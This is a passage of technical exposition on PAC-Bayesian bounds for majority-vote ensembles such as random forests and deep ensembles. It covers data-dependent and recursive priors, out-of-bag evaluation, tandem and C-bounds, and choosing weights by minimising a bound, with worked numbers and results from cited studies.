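We can reconcile this with the rule that voters and prior must not depend on the sample by treating the prior as a distribution over numbered places in the ensemble. We can give place 7 a prior weight of 0.01 without knowing which tree will fill it. Given the training part for place 7, the tree there is a fixed classifier, and $S_7$ is a fresh sample for it. The average of $e^{f}$ over draws of $S_7$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt{|S_7|}$, whatever the training part contained. This lets the proof exchange the average over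 the prior with the average over samples, which is the step that failed for the learner who memorised coin flips.

An example used to evaluate tree 7 may also have been used to train tree 8, so the errors of the two trees can depend on each other. The bound still holds, because the proof only uses the average of $e^f$ over the voters, and the expected value of an average does not depend on how its terms are correlated.

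It is also safe to use $n_{\min}$ for a voter with a larger evaluation part. If that part has $N$ examples, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{n_{\min}\mathrm{kl}}\big]\le\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}}\big]\Big)^{n_{\min}/N}\le\big(2\sqrt N\big)^{n_{\min}/N}\le2\sqrt{n_{\min}},$$

where kl stands for the divergence between the voter's measured error and its true error. The extra examples make the voter's measured error more reliable, but the bound takes no credit for them.

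The evaluation examples can still influence the prior by accident, which the bound does not allow. Suppose a learner grows 1,000 trees, keeps the 100 with the lowest errors on their evaluation parts, and then uses a uniform prior over those 100. The prior must instead cover all 1,000 trees, so putting equal weight on ten of them has a KL penalty of $\ln 100\approx4.61$ rather than $\ln 10\approx2.30$. Choices that use only a tree's training part, such as how far to prune it, add nothing to the penalty.

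Boosting does not fit this construction, because each voter's training depends on the mistakes of earlier ones. If an example helped to train voter 7, it affects how voter 8's training examples are weighted, even if voter 8 never trains on that example directly. Voter 8's error on the example is therefore not a valid held-out test.

### Out-of-bag examples

Bagging produces suitable splits without any extra work. Each of the $n$ draws in a bootstrap sample misses a given example with probability $1-1/n$. The probability that all $n$ draws miss it is

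$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^n\approx\frac1e\approx0.368.$$

About 36.8 percent of the examples are out of bag for any one tree and can be used to evaluate it. Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018), in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, used these out-of-bag examples to bound the error of standard random forests. They describe the bounds as coming "for free", because training already produces the evaluation sets and the algorithm needs no modification.

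For the tandem loss, an example must be out of bag for both trees in a pair. The two bootstrap samples are independent, so this happens with probability about $1/e^2$, or 13.5 percent. The sample size in the tandem bound is then the size of the smallest overlap between any two evaluation sets.

With 1,000 examples, the average tree has 368 out-of-bag examples and the average pair has 135. The smallest sets among 100 trees and their 4,950 pairs are usually around 340 and a little over 100. Let us take 330 and 100, and assume that the running example's ten chosen voters have the same error rates as before on these sets. For the Gibbs error, the right side of the theorem is

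$$\frac{\ln 10+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{330}}{0.05}}{330}\approx\frac{2.30+6.59}{330}\approx0.0269.$$

The limit on the Gibbs error is then 0.184, and the first-order bound on the vote's error rises from 0.292 to 0.367. For the tandem loss, the right side is

$$\frac{2\ln 10+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{100}}{0.05}}{100}\approx\frac{4.61+5.99}{100}\approx0.106.$$

With bagged voters, the limit on the tandem loss is 0.177, and the tandem bound is 0.707, up from 0.255 with voters fixed in advance. The tandem bound was lower than the first-order bound for the fixed voters but is nearly twice as high for the bagged ones.

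Most of this increase comes from the small overlaps, because the estimate of the tandem loss is much less certain with 100 evaluation examples per pair than with 330. If every pair had 330, the tandem bound would be 0.386 even with the doubled KL penalty. The C-bound and the offset bound need the same pairwise estimates. Lorenzen and colleagues found that the overlaps in their forests held too little data to estimate reliably how the errors of two trees were related.

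The binomial bound with seven voters drawn, which was the lowest for voters fixed in advance, is even worse here. Seven bootstrap samples all miss a given example with probability $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, so on average fewer than one example in 1,000 is usable.

With 10,000 examples and the same error rates, the smallest evaluation sets would have about 3,600 examples for single trees and 1,250 for pairs, giving a first-order bound of 0.248 and a tandem bound of 0.239. For the bagged trees in this example, the tandem bound therefore becomes tighter only at close to 10,000 examples.

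Random forests also have an out-of-bag error estimate, but it is not a guarantee. The trees that were not trained on a given example vote on its label, and the estimate is the share of examples that these votes get wrong. Lorenzen and colleagues note that it tends to be a good estimate in practice. However, in a forest of 100 trees, only about 37 vote on each example, and the group differs between examples, so the estimate never measures the error of the full forest. The PAC-Bayesian theorem does not cover this estimate.

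### How much to train on

Bagging uses large training samples, which is good for the trees but leaves little data for evaluating them. Thiemann and colleagues instead trained many weak classifiers on very small samples. They used kernel support vector machines, which separate the classes with a flexible boundary and become slow to train as the sample grows. In most of their experiments on eight data sets, a training sample with one more example than the number of input variables was enough. On a data set with 40 input variables and 2,000 examples, each machine would train on 41 examples and leave 1,959 to evaluate it. The weighted vote matched or nearly matched a single machine trained on all the data and tuned by cross-validation.

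The table shows how different splits would affect the running example. The error rates are the same in every row, which favours the rows with small training parts, since voters usually get worse with less training data.

| How the voters train | Smallest evaluation set, one voter | Smallest evaluation set, pair | First-order bound | Tandem bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
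| On 100 random examples each | 900 | 800 | 0.298 | 0.274 |
| On 500 random examples each | 500 | 220 | 0.333 | 0.466 |
| On bootstrap samples | 330 | 100 | 0.367 | 0.707 |
| By five-fold cross-validation | 200 | 0 | 0.420 | none |

In five-fold cross-validation, each voter trains on four fifths of the data and is evaluated on the remaining fifth. Two voters from different folds share no evaluation examples, so their tandem loss cannot be estimated. If the networks in a deep ensemble all train on the full data set, no examples are left to evaluate even one network, so the first-order bound cannot be computed either.

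Masegosa and colleagues suggest using larger evaluation parts to tighten the tandem bound, as long as the voters do not lose too much accuracy. How much they lose depends on the problem. If training on 100 examples instead of a full bootstrap sample doubled the tandem loss from 0.03 to 0.06, the tandem bound would still be far below 0.707. But the vote itself might be much less accurate, and the tighter bound would then be a poor reason to deploy it.

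### Crossed halves

Another way to keep the pairwise evaluation sets large is to let many voters share one. The learner divides the sample into halves $S_1$ and $S_2$, trains one set of voters on $S_2$, and uses $S_1$ to choose their weights and count their errors. It then does the same for a second set of voters with the halves swapped. Every example is used for both training and evaluation, but never for the same voter. Bastian and colleagues take this scheme from a 2019 paper by Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj and use it with random forests as the voters.

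Each half can also supply the prior for the voters trained on it, because that prior is independent of the half used to count their errors. Boosting is possible too, as long as the whole ensemble trains on one half, because its voters then don't depend on the other half.

The proof applies the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem once to each half, allowing each application to fail with probability $\delta/2$. Write $\hat g_1,\hat g_2$ for the two empirical Gibbs errors and $g_1,g_2$ for the true ones. Because the binary kl is jointly convex, averaging the two inequalities gives

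$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\frac{\hat g_1+\hat g_2}{2}\,\Big\|\,\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}\Big)\le\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt{n_i}}{\delta}}{n_i},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the halves. Suppose that each half of the running example has 500 examples and evaluates 100 voters, of which the learner picks ten, with the same error rates as before. The first-order bound is then 0.339 and the tandem bound 0.333. The tandem bound is less than half as large as with bagging, because every pair within a set of voters has all 500 examples of the other half for evaluation.

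Although the errors come from all 1,000 examples, the denominators are still 500. Training on one half and evaluating only on the other would give a slightly lower first-order bound, 0.333, without having to divide $\delta$. Crossing adds a second set of voters, which lets the ensemble learn from all the data.

The combined inequality bounds the average error of two predictors. If we merge the two sets of voters into one ensemble and halve all the weights, the merged Gibbs error is exactly $(g_1+g_2)/2$, so the first-order bound applies to the merged vote. The tandem bound also applies, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which makes the merged tandem loss at most the average of the two separate losses. But the bound does not account for mistakes that cancel between the two sets, and we cannot estimate this effect from the data because every example was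 used to train one set or the other.

Bastian and colleagues apply the scheme to the error rates of two whole votes instead of their Gibbs errors. Their combined result bounds the average of the two error rates, which is the error rate of a classifier that tosses a coin to choose between the votes. An average of 0.05 could mean error rates of 0.02 and 0.08. The bound does not apply directly to the merged vote, which can be wrong only where at least one of the two votes is wrong or tied. If ties count as errors, the merged vote's error rate is therefore at most the sum of the two error rates, or 0.10 in this example.

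### Priors learned from part of the data

The learner can use a similar split for the prior alone. In 2006, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed learning a prior from one part of the sample and computing the bound on the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, call such priors data-informed. A good one puts more weight on promising voters, which lowers the KL penalty, but the examples used to learn it no longer count towards $n$. Ambroladze and colleagues already observed that this does not always tighten the bound.

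For a small ensemble, learning the prior from part of the data rarely improves the bound. In the running example, the uniform prior gives a bound of 0.146 on the Gibbs error. If 500 of the 1,000 examples were used to learn a perfect prior, identical to the final weights, the KL penalty would vanish, but the bound from the other 500 examples would be 0.157. Even a perfect prior would improve the bound only if the learner could find it with fewer than about 260 examples.

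When the family of voters is huge, learning the prior from half the data can give a tighter bound. With a KL penalty of 200 and an empirical Gibbs error of 0.10, all 1,000 examples give a limit of 0.384. If a prior learned from half of them reduces the penalty to 20, the other half gives a limit of 0.225.

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj found a second use for the part of the data that shapes the prior. It can also train a single reference classifier $h^*$, which splits the Gibbs error in two:

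$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(h)]=\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(h)-L(h^*)]+L(h^*).$$

The remaining examples are then used to bound each term. The bound on the reference classifier's error has no KL penalty because that classifier is already fixed, but the bound on the first term, the *excess loss*, does. If the voters and the reference classifier mostly err on the same examples, the difference between their losses is usually zero and varies little, so a bound that accounts for small variance can be much tighter. The denominators still count only the examples that did not shape the prior.

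### Private priors

A prior may also use every example in the sample if no single example can influence it much. Differential privacy, developed to protect people whose records are in a database, is a precise version of this condition. A randomised procedure for choosing a prior is $\eta$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\eta$.

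A crude argument shows how this makes a data-dependent prior safe. Replacing all $n$ examples one at a time changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\eta n}$. The bound is therefore at most $e^{\eta n}$ times as likely to fail as it would be if the prior came from a separate sample. Using $\delta e^{-\eta n}$ in place of $\delta$ restores the guarantee and adds $\eta n$ to the numerator of the bound.

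With $\eta=0.05$ and 1,000 examples, that addition is 50, which is far too much. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* uses a sharper argument, in which the main addition is of the order of $\eta^2n$, or about 2.5. That is small for a neural network with a KL penalty in the hundreds, but it would cancel any possible gain in the running example, where the whole penalty is only 2.30. A small $\eta$ also requires a lot of randomness in the choice of prior, which limits how much a small sample can inform the prior.

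### Recursive PAC-Bayes

In Bayesian inference, the posterior from one batch of data can serve as the prior for the next, and nothing is lost by processing the data in batches. PAC-Bayesian bounds lacked this property. Seldin compares the usual procedure to a leaky pipeline, because the final bound depends only on the size of the last batch, whether the prior was learned from 50 examples or 50,000.

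Wu and colleagues repaired the leak with a new way of splitting the Gibbs error. Take two batches, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and a starting prior $\pi_0$ that does not depend on either. The learner uses $S_1$ to turn $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$, then uses $S_2$ to turn $\pi_1$ into the final posterior $\rho$. For any number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(h)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\rho[L(h)]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[L(h')]}_{\text{excess loss}}+\gamma\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[L(h')]}_{\text{Gibbs error of }\pi_1}.$$

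The gain comes from the last term. Relative to $\pi_0$, the distribution $\pi_1$ is a posterior, and the theorem allows, but does not require, a posterior to depend on all the data. We can therefore use both batches to bound the Gibbs error of $\pi_1$, even though $\pi_1$ depends only on $S_1$. For the excess loss, $\pi_1$ is the prior, so we can count errors only on $S_2$.

Setting $\gamma=\tfrac12$, as they do in their experiments, also makes the excess loss easier to estimate. If a voter drawn from $\rho$ and another drawn from $\pi_1$ both err on the same tenth of the inputs, the excess loss is $\tfrac12$ there and zero elsewhere, so it fluctuates half as much as the plain error. In general it can be $-\tfrac12$, $0$, $\tfrac12$ or $1$, which is too many values for the binary kl, so they write it as a sum of three yes-or-no variables and bound each separately. The learner may tune $\gamma$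 on $S_2$ only by choosing from a list fixed beforehand and dividing $\delta$ among its entries.

The same split works for more batches. If $B_{t-1}$ is the bound after batch $t-1$ and $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the bound on the next excess loss, then

$$B_t=\mathcal{E}_t+\gamma B_{t-1}.$$

The authors tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, each with 60,000 training examples. The last batch always contained half the data, and most earlier batches were half as large as the next one, so with eight batches the first had only 469 examples. The classifiers were neural networks with randomly drawn parameters. The table gives their average error on test data and the bound on their Gibbs error.

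| Method | MNIST, test error | MNIST, bound | Fashion-MNIST, test error | Fashion-MNIST, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed without data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior learned from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| The same, with a reference classifier | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 batches | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 batches | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
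| Recursive, 8 batches | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two batches, the recursive bound is looser than the one with a reference classifier, because half of the poor first bound carries over. With eight, the first bound hardly matters because it is halved seven times, which on MNIST reduces its contribution from 0.612 to 0.005. In the last step, the bound on the excess loss was 0.074 and the previous bound was 0.166, so the new bound is $0.074+\tfrac12\times0.166=0.157$, which matches the reported 0.158 up to rounding. The KL penalty per example fell from 0.031 in the second step to 0.0006 in the last, because each new prior was already close to the next posterior.

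These error rates are high for MNIST, where ordinary neural networks misclassify at most one or two percent of test images. The experiment is therefore evidence that recursion improves on other PAC-Bayesian methods under the same conditions, but weaker evidence that it can certify a competitive classifier. The experiment also did not test a majority vote. For a vote among these networks, the first-order bound would double the limit of 0.158 to 0.316. A random forest has less to gain from recursion, because its main difficulty is a shortage of out-of-bag examples, and a better prior does not add any.

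## Choosing the weights by minimising the bound

A PAC-Bayesian bound holds for every posterior at once, so a learner can use it as the training objective, and its value at the chosen weights is still a valid guarantee. If the search for the lowest bound stops early or gets stuck, the bound at the weights it reached still holds but is higher than necessary. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, use "self-bounding" for methods that return a classifier together with such a guarantee.

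### Two alternating steps

Thiemann and colleagues minimise the PAC-Bayes-$\lambda$ form of the bound on the Gibbs error. They hold $\lambda$ fixed while they find the best weights, then hold the weights fixed while they find the best $\lambda$, and repeat. For fixed $\lambda$, the part of the bound that depends on the weights is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L(h,S)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}{\lambda n}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\rho_\lambda)-\ln Z_\lambda}{\lambda n},\qquad \rho_\lambda(h)=\frac{\pi(h)\,e^{-\lambda n\hat L(h,S)}}{Z_\lambda},$$

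where $Z_\lambda$ is the constant that makes the weights $\rho_\lambda$ sum to one. The right side is smallest when $\rho=\rho_\lambda$, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Since $n\hat L(h,S)$ is the number of mistakes that voter $h$ makes on the sample, each extra mistake multiplies a voter's weight by $e^{-\lambda}$. The second step uses the closed formula for $\lambda$ given earlier. Neither step can raise the bound.

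Suppose three voters, all fixed in advance, make 200, 210 and 220 mistakes on 1,000 examples, and their mistakes overlap as much as independent mistakes would. With equal weights, their vote errs on about 11.4 percent of the examples. Starting from equal weights, the formula gives $\lambda=0.229$. The update then multiplies the second voter's weight by $e^{-2.29}\approx0.10$ for its ten extra mistakes, and the third voter's by about 0.01 for its twenty. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at about 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01. The first voter outweighs the other two combined, so the vote always matches it and errs on 20 percent of the examples.

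The next table compares these weights with equal ones and with the weights that minimise the tandem bound. The bounds come from inverting the binary kl with $\delta=0.05$.

| How the learner chose the weights | Weights | Vote's error | First-order bound | Tandem bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.114 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Minimising the first-order bound | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.200 | 0.509 | 0.915 |
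| Minimising the tandem bound | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.114 | 0.522 | 0.555 |

Minimising the first-order bound lowered it by 0.014 but nearly doubled the vote's error. The guarantee still holds, since the error of 0.20 is well below the bound of 0.509, but minimising this bound was a poor way to choose the weights.

More data makes the concentration worse, because the best $\lambda$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ while the gap between two voters' mistake counts grows in proportion to $n$. With 10,000 examples and the same error rates, the second voter's weight would be about 0.0001. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) point out in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* that, under standard conditions, the Bayesian posterior also concentrates on a single model as the data grow, because it represents uncertainty about which model is best and ignores how the models' errors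 combine.

### How the tandem bound spreads the weight

For the tandem bound with $\lambda$ fixed, Masegosa and colleagues give the gradient with respect to the weights. Setting it equal for all voters leads to a condition that resembles the first-order solution:

$$\rho(h)\;\propto\;\pi(h)\,\exp\Big(-\lambda n\sum_{h'}\rho(h')\,\hat L(h,h',S)\Big).$$

Here $\hat L(h,h',S)$ is the fraction of examples on which $h$ and $h'$ both err. Each voter's own error rate is replaced by its joint error, the rate at which it errs together with a voter drawn from the ensemble, which depends on the weights. When the first of the three voters has 91 percent of the weight, the drawn voter is usually the first voter itself, so its joint error is 0.186, close to its own error rate. The second voter's joint error is only 0.055. The search therefore moves weight back towards the second and third voters until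 the three joint errors are nearly equal. The joint error of two identical voters is no lower than their individual error rate, because they err together whenever either one errs.

The weights appear on both sides, so there is no direct formula for the solution. Masegosa and colleagues use gradient descent for the weights and keep the alternating update for $\lambda$. They stop when a round improves the bound by less than $10^{-9}$. If every pair of voters uses the same evaluation examples, the bound is convex in the weights for fixed $\lambda$, so descent finds the best weights for that $\lambda$.

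With out-of-bag examples, the problem may no longer be convex, because each pair of voters has its own evaluation set. In one of the paper's small examples, two voters err on the same one of two data points. If only that point is available to evaluate the pair, their estimated joint error is 1, although each voter's estimated error is one half. Two voters can't really err together more often than either errs alone, and such inconsistencies can create local minima. The learner may therefore miss a better set of weights, but the bound remains valid.

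The learner can also choose the weights with one bound and certify them with another. In the table, the weights that minimise the tandem bound have a tandem bound of 0.555 but a first-order bound of 0.522. If the learner decides beforehand to report the first-order bound, it can use all of $\delta$ for that bound and report 0.522, since it uses the tandem bound only to choose the weights. To report the lower of the two bounds instead, it must divide $\delta$ between them.

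### Minimising the C-bound

Germain and colleagues minimised the C-bound in 2015, despite its awkward ratio, for two labels and under two restrictions, which Masegosa and colleagues describe. For every voter, the set must also contain its mirror image, a voter that always predicts the opposite label. The posterior must also give each mirror pair the same total weight as the prior does, so the learner can only shift weight within a pair. If a voter is no better than guessing, so is its mirror image, and the learner can't remove the pair. It can make their votes cancel by weighting them equally, but the pair still contributes an error rate of one half to the Gibbs error.

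Other algorithms minimise the C-bound's value on the sample, without a KL penalty. MinCq does this by solving a quadratic program, which becomes slow on large data sets, and CB-Boost adds voters one at a time. The value they minimise does not itself bound the true error, and a valid bound computed afterwards can be close to 1.

Viallard and colleagues instead apply gradient descent to three valid versions of the C-bound. The first puts separate square-root limits on the Gibbs error and the disagreement. The second uses separate binary-kl limits, which the algorithm finds by repeated halving and then differentiates. The third limits the joint error and the disagreement together, so each step finds the worst pair of values that the data allow and then adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. All three need a barrier term to keep the search away from weights with a Gibbs error near one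 half, where the bound equals 1 and its gradient gives no direction. Wu and colleagues class this approach as minimising a surrogate. The barrier makes the objective differ from the bound, but the final bound is still valid because it holds for whatever weights the search returns.

The experiments on 16 two-label data sets used half of the training data to grow 100 trees and the other half to choose the weights. The table gives averages over the data sets.

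| Quantity minimised | Test error | Bound on the vote's error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order bound | 0.083 | 0.313 |
| Tandem bound | 0.059 | 0.393 |
| C-bound, square-root limits | 0.062 | 0.526 |
| C-bound, separate kl limits | 0.065 | 0.434 |
| C-bound, joint limits | 0.059 | 0.378 |
| C-bound on the sample, CB-Boost | 0.061 | 0.405 |
| C-bound on the sample, MinCq | 0.078 | 0.925 |

Viallard and colleagues conclude that the C-bound with joint limits tends to be tighter than the tandem bound. Their average supports this, but the tandem bound was lower on 12 of the 16 data sets, equal on one and higher on three. Those three were all small, and both bounds were above 0.79 on each. One of the tandem bounds there was 1.19, and counting it as 1 lowers the tandem average to 0.381, almost the same as the C-bound's 0.378. The simpler tandem bound is therefore little or no looser here, and it also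 works with more than two labels.

### Random forests

Masegosa and colleagues ran the main test of weight selection on forests in 2020. They used data sets of about 3,000 to 70,000 examples, set aside 20 percent of each for testing and grew 100 trees on bootstrap samples of the rest. They computed the bounds on out-of-bag examples, with a uniform prior and $\delta=0.05$, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They report 16 data sets in the text but list 17 in the tables. The next table shows six of these data sets.

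| Data set | Test error, equal weights | Test error, first-order minimised | Test error, tandem minimised | First-order bound, equal weights | Tandem bound, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 3.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.415 | 0.466 |
| MNIST | 3.1% | 16.0% | 3.2% | 0.396 | 0.359 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.8% | 20.7% | 11.9% | 0.494 | 0.549 |
| Adult | 16.9% | 19.1% | 17.0% | 0.452 | 0.579 |
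| Cod-RNA | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 0.187 | 0.172 |
| Protein | 33.0% | 49.4% | 33.4% | above 1 | above 1 |

Minimising the first-order bound raised the test error on 16 of the 17 data sets. The exception was a mushroom data set on which no forest made any errors. Minimising the first-order bound concentrated the weight on a few top trees, while minimising the tandem bound spread it over many.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of forests ten times per data set and reported the weights' effects in more detail. On MNIST, first-order minimisation reduced the average tree's error to 17.6 percent, from 18.7 percent with equal weights in the earlier experiment. But the tandem loss rose from 7.7 to 12.9 percent, so the trees' mistakes cancelled much less often. The vote made five times as many errors, while the first-order bound fell only from 0.396 to 0.380.

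Minimising the tandem bound avoided this damage but hardly improved the forests. In the 2020 experiments, it gave a lower test error than equal weights on five data sets, though never by as much as 0.1 percentage points, and a higher one on eleven, by up to 0.44 points on Protein. Fully grown trees in one forest are trained in the same way and about equally good, so equal weights are already close to the best choice.

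With equal weights, the first-order bound was lower than the tandem bound on 11 data sets and higher on five, and both were vacuous on Protein. The first-order bound therefore usually gave the better guarantee but the worse weights. The tandem bound was looser partly because few examples are out of bag for both trees in a pair. Masegosa and colleagues also tried bootstrap samples of half the usual size, which roughly tripled these overlaps. The tandem bound with equal weights then fell on 13 of the 16 data sets where it was not vacuous. On Splice, a set of about 3,000 DNA sequences, it fell from 0.437 to 0.358, while the test error rose from 3.0 to 3.4 percent. On Letter, where the smaller samples weakened the trees more, the bound rose from 0.466 to 0.516.

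Minimising the offset bound of Wu and colleagues gave weights about as accurate as minimising the tandem bound, and the two bounds were of similar size. The best offset was negative on 14 of the 16 data sets in their forest experiment. A positive offset helps when voters rarely err together, but the overlaps were too small to show this with confidence. The PAC-Bayes-Bennett version gave slightly more accurate weights. On Letter, its vote erred 3.8 percent of the time, the same as with equal weights, compared with 4.0 percent for the tandem weights.

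### Voters of different quality

Weights matter more when some voters are much better than others. Wu and colleagues built a second kind of ensemble from a decision tree, logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, naive Bayes and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, and trained each of the seven on its own bootstrap sample. The nearest-neighbour classifiers make similar mistakes, so this ensemble also tests whether a method detects near-duplicates.

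Here the tandem weights beat equal weights on 15 of 17 data sets. On Sensorless, a data set for diagnosing faults in electric motors, the equally weighted vote erred 18.2 percent of the time because weak voters dominated it. The tandem weights reduced the error to 2.1 percent, the same as the best single classifier's. On Letter, they reduced it from 6.9 to 5.4 percent, below the best single classifier's 6.7 percent.

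First-order minimisation gave almost exactly the same results as picking the best single classifier. It did better than equal weights on ten data sets and worse on seven, but its bounds were the lowest on all 17. On Letter, the first-order bound on the vote's error was 0.159 and the tandem bound was 0.268, although the tandem vote was more accurate, so a user who chose the vote with the lower bound would deploy the worse classifier.

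The offset bound was less reliable in this setting. On Sensorless, its average test error was 10.9 percent with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, which suggests that the search failed badly in one of the ten runs. The average bound was also higher, at 0.205 compared with 0.117 for the tandem bound.

### Ensembles of neural networks

The networks in a deep ensemble usually have the same architecture and train on the same data from different random starting points, so they have no out-of-bag examples. Hauptvogel and Igel therefore used labelled examples from the test set. They chose the weights and computed the tandem bound on half of it, measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This let the networks train on the full training set, but the weighted ensembles used labelled data that the equally weighted ones did not. Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge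 that a fair comparison would let the equally weighted ensemble train on those examples too.

When an ensemble contained only the final network from each standard training run, optimised weights matched the accuracy of equal weights to within 0.1 percentage points, with a slight gain on film reviews. A second set of experiments added checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). The next table gives guaranteed accuracies (1 minus the tandem bound), mostly for these larger ensembles. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

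| Network and data | Guaranteed accuracy, equal weights | Guaranteed accuracy, optimised weights | Measured accuracy, optimised vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.425 | 0.743 | 0.938 |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.966 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.791 |
| CNN-LSTM, film reviews | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.874 |
| ResNet50, retina photographs | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.912 |

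The large rise for ResNet20 comes mostly from discarding poor checkpoints. The ensemble combined five checkpoints from each of 24 training runs, and equal weights gave the early, less accurate checkpoints as much influence as the final networks. In a separate ResNet20 experiment without checkpoints, the guarantee was 0.718 both before and after optimisation.

The remaining gap between 0.743 and 0.938 comes mainly from the factor of 4 in the tandem bound. A guaranteed accuracy of 0.743 means an error bound of 0.257, and dividing by four gives an upper limit of about 0.064 on the tandem loss. The vote's error on the test images was 0.062. Two networks drawn from this ensemble therefore both misclassify an image at most about as often as the vote does, and even a perfect estimate of the tandem loss could not bring the bound close to the true error.

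Optimising the weights was most useful for protecting against bad voters. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, adding checkpoints with equal weights lowered accuracy from 0.794 to 0.780, and optimising the weights brought it back to 0.793. On film reviews, when the learning rate was repeatedly raised and lowered during training, accuracy was 0.741 with only the final networks and 0.874 with optimised weights over all the checkpoints. Hauptvogel and Igel argue that the method makes early stopping unnecessary, since the examples normally used to decide when to stop training can be used to choose the weights instead. A team that already has a validation set for early stopping would then need no extra data, but it would still need that set.

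Bagging would avoid held-out data, but each network would then see only about 63 percent of the distinct training examples. In Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, bagging made every ensemble less accurate. Accuracy fell from 0.938 to 0.929 for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, from 0.793 to 0.771 for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.912 to 0.896 on the retina photographs. The guaranteed accuracy also fell, to 0.691 for ResNet20 and to zero for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. Different starting points already make the networks diverse enough, so the extra diversity from bagging did not make up for the lost data. Hauptvogel and Igel expect the method to work best on large data sets, where some examples can be spared from training.

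These guarantees cover only the majority vote, whereas users of deep ensembles usually average the networks' predicted probabilities. The two rules had nearly the same measured accuracy in these experiments.

### Why the networks themselves must stay fixed

The guarantee would no longer hold if the gradient descent that minimises the tandem bound over the weights also adjusted the networks' parameters. The bound covers every weighting of a given list of voters, and its KL penalty measures only how far the weights move, so changing a network's parameters without changing its weight leaves the penalty the same.

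A large network could, for example, memorise the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images used to compute the bound. If every network in the ensemble did so, the empirical tandem loss would be zero, and equal weights would have no KL penalty. The formula would then give

$$4\Big(1-\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{5000}\ln\frac{2\sqrt{5000}}{0.05}\Big)\Big)\approx0.006,$$

an apparent guarantee of 99.4 percent accuracy, however badly the networks did on new images. This is the same failure as that of the learner who memorised coin flips and chose the prior afterwards.

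Masegosa (2020) and Ortega et al. (2022) trained networks jointly on objectives derived from second-order PAC-Bayesian bounds. Hauptvogel and Igel note that the final value of such an objective is not a valid bound for the trained ensemble. The objective may still help training, but Ortega et al. found no improvement over separately trained networks for larger architectures such as ResNet20.

A valid bound could be computed on fresh examples after training, or it could use a prior over the parameters so that the KL penalty also covers changes to the networks. The recursive PAC-Bayes experiments used a prior over the parameters.

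## Bounding the vote's own error directly

The first-order, tandem and binomial bounds are based on the mistakes of one, two or more voters drawn from the weights, multiplied by 2 or 4, rather than on the vote's own mistakes. We can avoid the multiplication by applying the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem to whole votes instead of single voters, but the theorem then covers a vote with random weights, and bounding the error of one fixed vote takes another step.

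### A distribution over whole votes

Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*, put the prior and the posterior over weight vectors. A weight vector $\rho$ lists the weights of all the voters, so each draw from the posterior $Q$ is a complete majority vote. If the voters are fixed before the data, so is the vote that each weight vector defines, and the theorem applies unchanged. For a prior $P$ over weight vectors, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

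$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim Q}[\hat L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho,S)]\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim Q}[L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)]\Big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

This limits the average error of votes drawn from $Q$, or equivalently the error of a classifier that draws new weights for every input. The learner can't put all of $Q$'s probability on a single weight vector, because each one has prior probability zero, which would make the KL penalty infinite.

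The random weights follow Dirichlet distributions, the standard family for weights that sum to one. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ per voter, and its density is proportional to $\prod_j\rho_j^{\alpha_j-1}$. Voter $j$'s average weight is $\alpha_j/\sum_i\alpha_i$. If every parameter is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Larger parameters concentrate the draws around the average weights, and parameters below 1 favour draws in which a few voters have most of the weight.

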